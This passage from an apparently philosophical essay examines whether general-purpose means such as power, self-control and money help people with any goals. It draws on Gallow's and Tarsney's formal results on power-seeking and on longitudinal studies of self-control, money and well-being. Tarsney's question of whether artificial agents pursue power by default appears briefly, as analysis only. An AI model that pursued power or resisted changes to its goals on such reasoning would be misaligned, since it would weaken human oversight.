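Gallow still finds three biases. One is that if Sia's values follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. An act with only one possible result may suit her very well or very badly, whereas an act with many possible results tends to fall in the middle. Acts with only one possible result are therefore more often her best choice, and also more often her worst.

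Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* later, but is sure to choose *a* if she changes her desires now. The possible results are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Finally, a Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later. If a game offers her five prizes, one per day, and ends when she takes one, she takes the first only if it is her favorite, which happens one time in five. But this bias is not a preference for safety or wealth. Gallow imagines a version of Russian roulette in which the safe option ends the game, while anyone who survives a shot gets to choose again. All else equal, a Sia who can commit to a plan will probably take the first shot, because most of the available plans begin with one.

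Gallow adds that having more options can have drawbacks. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more than one's neighbors can cause resentment. Power would always be useful if we defined it as having no drawbacks, but Gallow points out that birthday candles without drawbacks would always be useful too.

### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in these arguments while assuming as little as possible. Tarsney describes a person's position by the lotteries they could bring about from it. A lottery is a list of chances, such as a 50 percent chance of becoming a concert pianist, 30 percent of becoming a music teacher and 20 percent of becoming an accountant. People have more power if they can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

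A person's goals give each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and the person picks the lottery with the highest expected value. Tarsney assumes only three things about how likely different goals are: shuffling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of goals is impossible, and nobody is indifferent to everything. Tarsney calls goals that meet these conditions "randomly generated". Four definitions of "wider" give different results.

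| Definition | What the stronger position allows | How often people with random goals choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries in the weaker position, and others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | The same, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabeled copy of the lotteries in the weaker position, and others | At least half the time |
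| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | More than half the time |

The results hold for every distribution of goals that meets Tarsney's three conditions. "Always" means with probability 1.

When one person's options include all of another's, the first person's position comes close to dominating the second's. The planner can do nearly anything the gambler can from now on. If she wanted to be ruined, she could empty her account at the casino tonight. Tarsney assumes that agents always carry out the best plan open to them, so we have to represent the gambler's weak will as a shorter list of lotteries he can bring about. Someone with random goals might have no use for the planner's extra options, and would then be indifferent between the two positions. But any lottery that only she can bring about would serve some goals better than anything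 open to him, so more than half of people with random goals would pick her position.

The planner could also give away her money and join the abbey, but her position still doesn't include the monk's, because she can't do everything he can. For example, she can't have prayed for twenty years by the end of the year. His position doesn't include hers either, because he can't have her savings or her freedom to marry.

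Interiority is more demanding. It requires that, for every lottery available in the weaker position, the stronger position lets a person move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Anyone who prefers one outcome to another then does strictly better in the stronger position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might make such shifts possible, but admits that this requires "quite a bit of idealization."

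These results support some of the usual examples of things that help with any goal. A dead person can't influence anything, while a living person can usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival brings at least as much power in the sense of inclusion. Free information can't reduce anyone's power either, because a person can ignore it. For example, if the young man spends a free weekend at the abbey before choosing, he can still make any choice he could have made on Friday.

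Gallow might complain that all this is true almost by definition. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that people would take risks for more power. How much risk they would accept can depend greatly on their goals. Suppose a woman now has a one-in-three chance of each of three outcomes. By going to night school, she could raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the other two at 1/4 each, but she risks the strain leaving her with the outcome she likes least. If she values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, night school raises her expected value from 0.33 to 0.5, so it is worth any risk below one in three. If she values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, her expected value rises only from 0.67 to 0.75, so night school is worth it only if the risk is below one in nine. More power is better in both cases, but we can't infer from this how much she should give up for it.

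The two permuted definitions compare how much people can do without requiring that they can do the same things. They could in principle rank the planner against the monk, if some relabeling of outcomes turned each of his lotteries into one of hers. But Tarsney shows that having more power under permuted inclusion sometimes gives no advantage. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. Going down gives a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two from going down, so going down brings more power. But everyone who prefers the first outcome to the second will go up and everyone with the opposite preference will go down, so the odds of going either way are exactly even.

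The stronger position regains its advantage under permuted interiority, which means that a relabeled copy of the weaker position lies well inside the stronger one. People with random goals are equally likely to prefer the weaker position or its copy, and some are indifferent between them. Those who are indifferent do strictly better by choosing the stronger position. So do people who only slightly prefer the original to the copy, and because of them, more people do better with the stronger position than with the weaker one. But people who strongly prefer something available only in the weaker position will still choose it, as a man who wants silence above everything might choose the abbey.

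Someone like the monk may object to having power as such. Tarsney notes that if people can have such aversions, of any strength, we can't say that everyone will choose the more powerful position. But if we know nothing about people's goals, they are as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the "more than half" results may still hold. Tarsney leaves this open, along with the question of when one person's power reduces another's.

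### The secure life and the ambitious life

All four definitions leave some positions unranked, and Tarsney's fifth result is that this is unavoidable. Any ranking of every possible position will fail for some pair of positions under at least one distribution of goals that meets the three conditions. Either people with random goals will not be more likely to choose the higher position, or the two positions will tie and people will be more likely to choose one of them.

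The proof uses two positions that people rank differently depending on how easy they are to please. Suppose a young musician will become a concert pianist, a music teacher or an accountant. In a secure position, she can rule out any one of these but has no control over which of the other two she gets, so each has a chance of 1/2. In an ambitious position, she can raise the chance of any one to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. Savings and a broad education might put her in the secure position. An influential friend who will help her once, in any field she chooses, might put her in the ambitious one.

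| Her goals | Secure position | Ambitious position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes two outcomes equally and dislikes one | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: likes one outcome and dislikes the other two equally | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If her only goal is to avoid becoming an accountant, the secure position guarantees success, while the ambitious position leaves a one-in-five chance of failure. If her only goal is to become a pianist, the secure position gives her an even chance and the ambitious position a better one.

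Suppose that 99 percent of people have goals very close to the easy-to-please kind and the remaining 1 percent have goals of every other kind. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and people with random goals will nearly always choose the secure position. If 99 percent have goals close to the hard-to-please kind instead, people with random goals will nearly always choose the ambitious position. A complete ranking has to put the secure position above, below, or level with the ambitious one, and each of these is wrong for at least one of the two distributions.

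Which position she should choose depends on how much she values the middle outcome. Suppose she values her favorite outcome at 1, her least favorite at 0 and the middle one at *m*. The secure position is then worth 1/2 + *m*/2, and the ambitious position is worth 3/5 + *m*/5. These are equal when *m* is 1/3, so she should choose the secure position if *m* is higher and the ambitious one if it is lower.

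Adopting a complete measure anyway doesn't remove the disagreement. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest chance a person could have of bringing about an outcome in a given set, then averages these chances over every set of outcomes. The musician's average is about 0.69 in the secure position and 0.65 in the ambitious one. But the higher average gives her no reason to choose security if she wants only to be a pianist.

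The problem does not arise for someone with absolute power, who could bring about any outcome for certain and so would be at least as well placed as anyone else to achieve any goal. Near-absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney thinks this matters for predicting what very capable machines would do. But even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and pursuing power usually brings risks and rules out some attractive options, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life."

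### What we would need to know about people's goals

Even without a complete ranking, we can say that the planner is better placed than the gambler for nearly everything either might do next, and that recovering from an illness or learning something without giving anything up helps nearly everyone. In each case, the person in the better position has more possibilities and has lost almost none. The monk's vow, the surgeon's career and the musician's choice each open some possibilities and close others, so we need to know something about goals to rank them.

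We may not need to know much. The town is better than the abbey for anyone who gives company a weight of more than a half, so rough knowledge of the young man's tastes could settle his case. For the musician, it would help to know how people usually feel about their second choices. If the values of the three outcomes were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, her second choice would be equally likely to fall anywhere between her best and her worst, and she should choose security in two cases out of three. The kind of average Turner and colleagues use would also favor security, by 0.625 to 0.6. But human goals are not random numbers, and if most people who train as pianists would see any other career as a failure, ambition would suit most of them better.

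The economists Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine data on which sets of options a person first chooses with data on how often the person later picks each option. Under their assumptions, we can infer both how likely each taste is and how strong it is from the combined data, but not from choices between sets alone. We can also infer when the person has overlooked a taste. For example, a woman of twenty may see no value in being able to have children and then want them badly at thirty-five.

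We could use such data to estimate what people are likely to want, but not to judge which goals are worth having. Unless we excluded cruel goals, a loan shark's wish to frighten his debtors would get some weight, just as a nurse's wish to cure her patients would. We also have to decide whose goals to count. If nine people in ten want children at some point, a twenty-year-old who doesn't know what she will want has a good reason to keep that possibility open. A sixty-year-old monk who has known for forty years that he doesn't want children has much less reason to do so.

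## Evidence from human lives

Researchers have followed large groups of people for decades to find out whether self-control, good judgment and money help them live well. Most people want some of the same things, such as decent health and tolerable work, so a trait could be useful to nearly everyone even if no formula can rank every possible position. But the researchers usually decided what counted as doing well, and few asked the participants what their goals were.

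### A thousand children in Dunedin

One study of self-control follows 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. During their childhood, parents, teachers and observers rated whether they gave up easily, acted without thinking or had trouble waiting their turn. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), Terrie Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and their colleagues compared these ratings with how the children had turned out at 32. Those with less self-control had more health problems, addictions, money troubles and criminal convictions, even after the researchers adjusted for IQ and social class.

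Jarrett (2011), in *Childhood self-control linked with multiple outcomes at age 32*, reports that among the fifth of children with the most self-control, 11 percent had serious health problems and 13 percent had committed crimes as adults. Among the fifth with the least, the figures were 27 and 43 percent. Children slightly above average also did better than those at the average, so the pattern did not come only from a few very impulsive children.

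The most recent assessment, at age 45, included 94 percent of the participants still alive (Moffitt, 2022). *Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife* reports that participants who had more self-control as children had aged more slowly and were better prepared for the health, financial and social demands of later life.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned self-control at random. A calm home might make a child both more patient and healthier. To check this, the researchers looked at 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at twelve. Both twins grew up in the same family, so the home is a less likely explanation. But non-identical twins differ genetically, and we can't infer much about adult life from how they were doing at twelve.

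The ratings may also have measured bad behavior rather than self-control. Fergusson, Boden and Horwood, in *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, repeated the analysis with about 1,000 people born in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1977. Childhood self-control predicted 13 of 14 outcomes by age 30, all except depression. But after the researchers adjusted for childhood aggression and other conduct problems, sex, IQ and social class, it predicted only violent offending, welfare dependence, income and getting a university degree.

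This adjustment may remove too much. Self-control and conduct problems had a correlation of −0.76, so they are difficult to separate statistically. If a boy hits his classmates because he can't control his temper, the hitting is one of the ways in which poor self-control harms him. In *Attention and behavior problems in childhood predict adult financial status*, Koepp, Watts and Gershoff (2023) ran a similar analysis on American and British children and found much the same pattern as in Dunedin, but they described the trait as attention and behavior problems rather than self-control.

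### The marshmallow test

The psychologist Walter Mischel measured self-control more directly. An experimenter left a preschool child alone with a treat and promised a larger one if the child waited. Children who waited longer went on to get higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The correlation with math scores was 0.57, but it came from only 35 children, all at a Stanford University preschool.

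Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used data on 918 American children and focused on the 552 whose mothers had not finished college. Each additional minute a child waited at age four predicted about a tenth of a standard deviation more achievement at 15. This was half the size of the original association, and it shrank by two thirds after they adjusted for family background, early ability and home environment. Most of the difference was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. Waiting barely predicted behavior at 15.

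Sperber (2024) studied 702 members of the same group at age 26. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index, with correlations of 0.17 in each case, but after adjustment, waiting time was associated with almost none of the adult outcomes. One weakness of both analyses is that the test stopped after seven minutes. More than half of the children reached the limit, so the researchers could not distinguish a child who would have lasted eight minutes from one who would have lasted an hour.

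The result also depends on what the child wants. The experimenters checked that each child preferred the larger treat, but a four-year-old who prefers two marshmallows to one may still sensibly decide that the second isn't worth seven minutes alone in a strange room.

These results make it hard to believe that willpower at age four determines much about a person's life. They are less of a problem for the Dunedin findings, which rest on ratings by several people over many years. Watts told the Association for Psychological Science that teaching children to delay gratification, without changing their broader abilities, would probably have very small effects later (*A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*).

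Experiments could show whether self-control itself makes the difference. In a randomized trial that Sperber mentions, training for boys with serious behavior problems raised their incomes and reduced their reliance on welfare as adults. The boys also learned social skills, so self-control may not explain all of the improvement. Sperber also cites another program for young children that had no long-term effect. Helping very impulsive children control themselves probably makes them better at many things. There is much less evidence that an already disciplined person gains from more discipline.

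### Choosing well and choosing the best

In a 2007 study, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 adults tasks that tested decision skills, for example whether they would abandon a failing plan after spending money on it, and whether rewording the same options changed their choices. These skills are close to what philosophers call instrumental rationality. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives. The correlation was 0.29, and some of the association remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and social background.

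Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, later looked individually at the outcomes, which range from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* explains that each outcome is weighted by the share of people who avoided it, among those who could have had it, so rarer outcomes count for more. For example, if 60 percent of people who have married have never divorced, a divorce counts for 0.6. If only 10 percent of people who buy groceries have never let any go bad, letting groceries go bad counts for 0.1.

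This scoring method is a reasonable way to avoid choosing the weights by hand. But it gives a worse score to a woman who leaves a violent husband than to one who stays, and to a man who risks bankruptcy to start a theater than to one who never tries. The participants also reported their own outcomes, and people with good judgment may remember their mistakes differently from people without it.

People can show good judgment without looking for the best option. The economist Herbert Simon distinguished maximizers, who look for the best, from satisficers, who stop when they find something good enough. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed students at 11 American colleges as they looked for jobs in 2001 and 2002. The students answered questions about how they made choices, such as whether they kept changing radio stations in case something better was on.

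| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Bad feelings at the end of the search (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers even when their jobs paid the same. They spent more time imagining jobs they weren't pursuing and more often wished they had looked at more options. This fits Gallow's point that having more options has drawbacks, though here people added the options themselves.

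The study began with 548 students, but only 56 percent answered the final survey, and the salary analysis included fewer than 150. The researchers did not assign anyone to search harder, so a restless temperament might explain both the searching and the disappointment. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* reports that maximizing does not predict how people do at work especially strongly, however researchers measure it.

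Whether the maximizers chose well depends on what they wanted. Someone who took a job to pay off her parents' mortgage would care a lot about an extra $7,430 a year and perhaps little about feeling anxious in May. Someone who wanted to enjoy going to work would have done better to stop looking sooner. The researchers measured salary and satisfaction but didn't ask the students which mattered more to them.

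### Lottery winners and monthly checks

The effects of money are easier to study than those of self-control because lotteries distribute money at random. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) analyzed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players, collected 5 to 22 years after a draw. It compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts.

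Winning $100,000 after tax in a lottery raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect did not appear to fade over the years. Winners were also more satisfied with their finances, but the gains in happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero. The main weakness is that the players lived in Sweden, where the state pays for most health care and provides a pension. The same prize might help someone who can't afford a doctor much more.

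Few of the winners behaved like our gambler. Lindqvist and colleagues report that, in earlier research, Swedish winners spent the money slowly, worked slightly less, and often bought low-risk bonds. So most people can probably turn a windfall into something they want, although doing so doesn't seem to make them much happier.

People with higher incomes feel somewhat better from day to day. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalyzed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded on their phones how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose with income, even among people with high incomes. But among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, the improvement stopped at around $100,000 a year. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money doesn't relieve some of the miseries that remain, such as bereavement, heartbreak and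 depression.

The differences in happiness were small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was only 0.09, and people with household incomes of $250,000 were about five points happier on a 100-point scale than people with $15,000. In earlier research by Kahneman and Angus Deaton, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. These studies compared different people at one time, so they don't show how someone's happiness would change if their income rose.

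In a recent American experiment, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week and mainly gained leisure. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money reduced stress at first, but the improvement didn't last. One weakness is that participants knew the payments would end, so few could safely plan their lives around them.

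An economist interested in earnings might be disappointed by the lost working hours, while a father who spent them picking up his son from school might consider them the best use of his money.

### Whose idea of success

If the Dunedin researchers assessed the monk, he might do well on the medical tests, and he would have no addictions or convictions. But Moffitt's list of financial outcomes includes income, occupational prestige, home ownership, investments and a retirement plan, and he would have little or none of these, except perhaps prestige. The researchers also ask participants whether saving for the future is important to them, so if he answered honestly, he would get a worse score for having different values.

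Moffitt gives several reasons why self-control may be more necessary now than in the past. Food is everywhere, office jobs involve little exercise, divorce is easy, and marketers are good at getting people to spend. These are good reasons to want self-control in a rich modern country, but they also suggest that its benefits depend on where a person lives. Moffitt also assumes that people want to stay slim, married and solvent.

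Some of the outcomes are much harder to dismiss, because lung disease, addiction and prison get in the way of raising children, writing novels and nursing the sick. An addicted monk would also struggle to follow the rule of his order. The findings on health and addiction are therefore better evidence than those on home ownership for step 1 of the argument from usefulness, that some traits help with nearly any end. *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study* also reports that childhood self-control predicts life satisfaction, which people can find in many different kinds of life.

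Life satisfaction is not the same as success at one's goals. A novelist may be miserable after finishing a great book, or content years after giving up on one. In a commentary on the Dunedin findings, the psychologist Duckworth (2011) wrote that some people are better than others at "doing what we want to want," with benefits in every major area of life. That may well be true, but to test it, researchers would have to ask people what they want to want.

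### Progress on people's own goals

In *Resources, Personal Strivings, and Subjective Well-Being*, Ed Diener and Frank Fujita (1995) had 195 college students list what they typically tried to do in everyday life, then compared these aims with resources such as money, intelligence, family support and social skills. A resource was more closely associated with well-being if it was relevant to the student's own aims. Students also tended to choose aims that suited their resources. People may therefore look well equipped for their goals partly because they gave up the goals they weren't equipped for, which matters for the argument from usefulness.

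Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser (1998), in *Pursuing Personal Goals*, followed students over time and found that those with better social skills and self-control made more progress on goals they had set themselves. This is fairly direct evidence for step 1, since the students had different goals. Progress also tended to improve their well-being, but how much depended on the goal. However, the students judged their own progress, and the study did not include people with more unusual goals, such as those who have taken a vow of poverty.

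Self-control may help people reach their goals more by limiting the temptations they meet than by helping them resist. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017), in *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, asked 159 students about their temptations several times a day for a week, and later about progress on their goals. Students who met fewer temptations made more progress, but those who resisted temptation more often did not. If this holds more widely, the monk has arranged his life very well, since an abbey has a strict timetable and no gambling. The gambler might gain more by moving away from the casino than by trying to walk past it every night.

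The best evidence on whether money helps people with different goals comes from about 12,000 people who entered selective American colleges in 1976. As freshmen, they rated how important it was to them to be very well off financially. *Zeroing in on the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Carol Nickerson, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, 2003) compared these ratings with their incomes and satisfaction nearly two decades later. Kahneman, who worked on the study, described related results in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People with high incomes were more satisfied than those with low incomes by 0.57 points on a five-point scale among those who had called being well off essential, but by only 0.12 points among those who had called it unimportant.

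So money made almost five times as much difference to people who had wanted it. Even the others seem to have gained a little on average, which supports a modest version of step 1. But an average gain of 0.12 could include many people who gained nothing and some who would have been better off with less. It therefore doesn't support step 4, the claim that general-purpose means are good for anyone. Railton and the followers of Hume would expect a result like this.

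These were students at selective colleges, and their incomes were not randomly assigned. Some had probably changed their minds about money by their late thirties. Kahneman adds that becoming accomplished in a performing art was the least promising goal for later satisfaction. This might reasonably discourage our young musician, though she might reply that her goal is to play the piano, not to report high satisfaction.

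### When money becomes the point

Some people start saving for a purpose and end up caring mainly about the savings. Helga Dittmar and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, combined results from 259 samples and found that people who put a high value on money and possessions tended to have lower well-being. The correlation was −0.19 for the most common measures of materialism, but only about −0.1 for measures of how much people cared about money alone, so wanting to be rich may matter less than believing that possessions make a life successful.

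Most of this evidence is correlational. Lonely or insecure people may turn to shopping for comfort, which would make materialism a result of unhappiness as much as a cause. Wanting a lot of money may lower satisfaction partly because most people don't get it. Among the college students, those who had wanted to be rich were less satisfied on average, but the gap shrank as their incomes rose.

Even so, these findings give some support to the earlier worry about step 5, that people can focus so much on acquiring means that they neglect their ends.

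### A study that would tell us more

A better study would ask several thousand adults to describe their main goals and what would count as progress. Researchers would then randomly give some participants money, some training in self-control or decision-making, and some nothing. Years later, judges who know only what each participant said at the start could check their progress, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on people's opinions of their own success. The researchers could then see whether each kind of help works for parents, novelists, politicians and monks separately.

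Unusual goals would be the hardest to study. Reliably detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people who get help and 175 who don't. If one person in a hundred has goals like the monk's, a random sample would need about 35,000 people to include enough of them. Recruiting in monasteries, orchestras and political parties would be much cheaper, but the results would be weaker evidence of how common such exceptions are.

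The researchers would also need to record how people's goals changed. Suppose a woman wants to become a pianist, receives $50,000, and two years later is happily running a bakery. She has failed at her original goal and succeeded at her new one. If she discovered that she likes baking more, the money helped her. If she stopped practicing because she thought she could never be good enough, she may be closer to Elster's fox. A count of achieved goals would be the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to ask her why she changed her mind, ideally more than once.

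## When one person's goals conflict

Most people have more than one goal. Someone may want to raise children, write a novel and win office, and she may be able to do any one of these but not all three. Step 1 of the argument from usefulness is about each goal separately, so it doesn't establish which goals a person can achieve together.

### Either goal, but not both

Suppose the planner will have 100 units of free time over the next ten years. Writing a good novel would take 60 of them, and so would winning a seat in the legislature.

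| Free time | Novel | Office | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | No | No | No |
| 100 units | Yes | Yes | No |
| 110 units | Yes | Yes | No |
| 120 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 100 units of time, she can achieve either goal but not both. If she divides her time equally, she ends up with an unfinished novel and a lost election. A list of the goals she can achieve would have the same two entries whether she had 100 units or 120, even though the extra 20 would let her achieve both.

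If she can free up those 20 units by paying someone to clean the house, money removes the conflict, which is a good argument for general-purpose means. But if she also wants to have children, which would take another 60 units, she needs 180. With 120 units she has to give up one of the three goals, and with 110 she still has to give up two.

Comparing people one goal at a time can also give the wrong result. Suppose a friend has only 95 units but, unlike the planner, can turn anything that happens to her into fiction. Running for office would save her 30 units of work on her novel, so the two goals together would take her 90. The planner has more time to spare for either goal, but only her friend can achieve both. We could fix this by treating each combination of goals as a further goal, but five goals have 26 combinations of two or more, and ten goals have 1,013.

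It also matters whether a person can pursue the goals one after another. Dorsey (2011), in *First steps in an axiology of goals*, distinguishes projects that aim at a particular achievement, such as climbing K2, from projects that consist in keeping something up, such as being a philosopher. A climber can go into politics after reaching the summit, but someone whose goal is to be a monk has to keep living as one.

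Dorsey's example of a very successful life is John Buchan's. Buchan wrote *The Thirty-Nine Steps* and was also a barrister, soldier, publisher, historian and Member of Parliament. He had four children and was Governor-General of Canada when he died, all despite poor health. Dorsey is tempted to say that nobody he has heard of had a life that was better for the person living it. Buchan was obviously very able, but his goals also fitted together unusually well. A barrister can write thrillers in the evenings, but someone who wants both to live as a monk and to bring up four children has to choose between them.

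Some conflicts would remain even if a person had unlimited time. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank, for example, because robbery would go against a concern for fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, even if there were no chance of getting caught. Thorstad admits to being willing to bend these scruples occasionally, but not to abandon them for a large gain.

This is a problem for step 3, which says that whatever raises a person's ability to achieve their ends is good for them. The stolen money might help with nine of a person's ten goals and still be bad for them overall because the robbery set back the tenth. So to judge whether something is good for a person, we need to know how much each goal matters to them as well as how many goals it helps with.

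### Choosing between a novel and an election

With 100 units, the planner has to choose. She can use means-end reasoning to work out how to write the novel, how to win the seat, and that she doesn't have time for both. She can use it to choose between them only if the two goals serve some further goal, or if she can measure them on the same scale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. Philosophers often call such goods incommensurable, but the entry calls them "incomparable" and reserves "incommensurable" for goods that can't be placed on a common scale.

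Even if neither career is better than the other, the two are probably not equally good. Suppose the law firm offers an extra $500 a year. The improved legal career is clearly better than the original one. If the original were exactly as good as the musical career, the improved one would be better than the musical career too. But an extra $500 doesn't seem to be enough to make the legal career better than the musical one.

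The planner can run the same test with time. Suppose she finds a way to finish the novel in 58 units instead of 60. If the novel and the seat were exactly tied, saving two units should tip the choice toward the novel. She would be glad of the extra time but would probably still be undecided.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses this test to argue that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par." To show that they are comparable, she imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, then improves the sculptor a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that no small improvement could make the sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

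This argument isn't conclusive, because many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing all of them does. John Broome instead thinks a small improvement fails to decide the matter because "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is. The practical result is much the same on either view, since the planner can't determine from the facts about means whether to write or run for office.

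Asking herself how much she cares about each goal may not settle the question, because people's answers can depend on how the question is asked. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 vacation days and a job paying $36,500 with 5. Most chose the higher salary. Later, the students said what salary would make a job with 5 vacation days exactly as attractive as the first job. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job.

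If students don't have a settled view about ten days of vacation, the planner may not have one about a novel and a political career. Some philosophers think that practical reason requires people to coordinate all of their ends. Kim replies that people can't have coherent preferences about every possible outcome, such as winning a donkey in a blue hat. Demanding this would be like asking people to rank how startling they find sounds that only dogs can hear. But the planner only has to compare two careers, and her difficulty is that she may understand both well and still have no answer.

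### Something to live for

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, thinks means-end reasoning can help people choose even their final ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. She decides to become a surgeon. Choosing surgery is a means to an end she already has, which is to settle on a career. But she may come to practice surgery for its own sake, so her reason for pursuing it can differ from her reason for choosing it.

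Schmidtz calls an aim like Kate's, to find a career, "maieutic," from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other aims. The aim disappears once she has achieved it, since someone who has become a surgeon is no longer looking for a career. Similarly, he says, Kate may have started looking for a husband because she wanted someone to love, but if her husband dies, she can't simply go back to looking, because she had come to love him in particular.

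Schmidtz sees a more general aim behind these, which is to have something to live for. People can use this aim to compare possible ends. Ending world hunger is more important than coaching children's football, but someone who feels overwhelmed by the problem of world hunger and enjoys teaching children to punt may have more to live for as a coach. Taking on more projects can also leave a person with less to live for if she has to hurry from one to another without putting her heart into any of them.

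The test supports some general-purpose means. In another of Schmidtz's examples, Bob thinks being high on drugs is good in itself. If he spends his life that way, he will become worse at pursuing goals and care less about them. Other people will also stop relying on him, so he will lose one of the main things that make people feel their actions matter.

When nothing favors one end over the other, Schmidtz thinks it is rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. A man who can't decide between two cars will eventually be better off buying either one than continuing to walk. The planner also has to decide in time, because each of her goals takes 60 of her 100 units and she will lose both if she spends more than 40 making up her mind.

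This is sensible advice, and it explains why the planner needs to choose something. But an end can give a person plenty to live for without being worth pursuing. The retired woman who sends cruel letters to grieving families may get up every morning full of purpose. Schmidtz does allow criticism of people who are content with their ends. A chess grand master may think chess supremely important because his devotion to it has left him unable to care about anything else. If the letter writer has become like that, Schmidtz can say she has less to live for than she could have had. But if she also loves gardening and her grandchildren, Schmidtz's test gives her no clear reason to stop writing the letters.

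### Values that fit together

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius puts the problem of combining goals at the center of her theory of well-being. According to a review of her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfill their values over the long term. On her account, valuing something means wanting it, having feelings about it, and judging that it gives you reasons. A person's values should suit their emotions, survive reflection, and be possible to fulfill together over time.

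On this theory, a man obsessed with money makes a mistake by his own standards if the obsession leaves him with too little of the other things he values. A woman who doesn't value her health still has reason to look after it if she needs it for the things she does value. Tiberius can therefore recommend health to nearly everyone without claiming that it is good regardless of what a person wants.

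Tiberius, in *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, advises people whose goals conflict to reinterpret their values as well as decide which matter most. Someone who values fun might go snowboarding in their thirties and ballroom dancing in their sixties. Success at work might mean promotions early on and, near retirement, a small contribution to something larger. The planner might realize that she values politics as a way to be useful to her town. If a seat on the school board takes only 35 units, she can have both that and the novel, which would take 95 units together.

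This resembles Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Tiberius's theory gives the planner some ways to check whether her change is like the fox's. She can ask whether she would still approve of it after thinking about it, and whether she actually enjoys school board meetings. Tiberius warns that people can get these answers wrong. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as a reader of great literature may not want to notice that classic novels put them to sleep.

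There are also limits to how a person can make room for another goal. The planner could hire a ghostwriter and spend almost no time on her novel. But in a later chapter with Jason Raibley, Tiberius describes well-being as realizing one's values through one's own agency, according to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*. If the planner values writing a novel herself, hiring a ghostwriter doesn't help her realize that value.

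People whose feelings never match their values are a problem for the theory. Suppose the monk still longs for children at fifty but keeps his vow because he judges it right. The reviewer thinks Tiberius may have to say the monk's life is going well as long as the longing doesn't interfere with his prayers, which some people will find hard to accept. Dahlia, one of Tiberius's examples, gives all her time and money to fighting climate change and neglects everything else she values. Tiberius says Dahlia sacrifices her long-term well-being for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer replies that if Dahlia couldn't live with herself otherwise, this may be the best life open to her by her own values.

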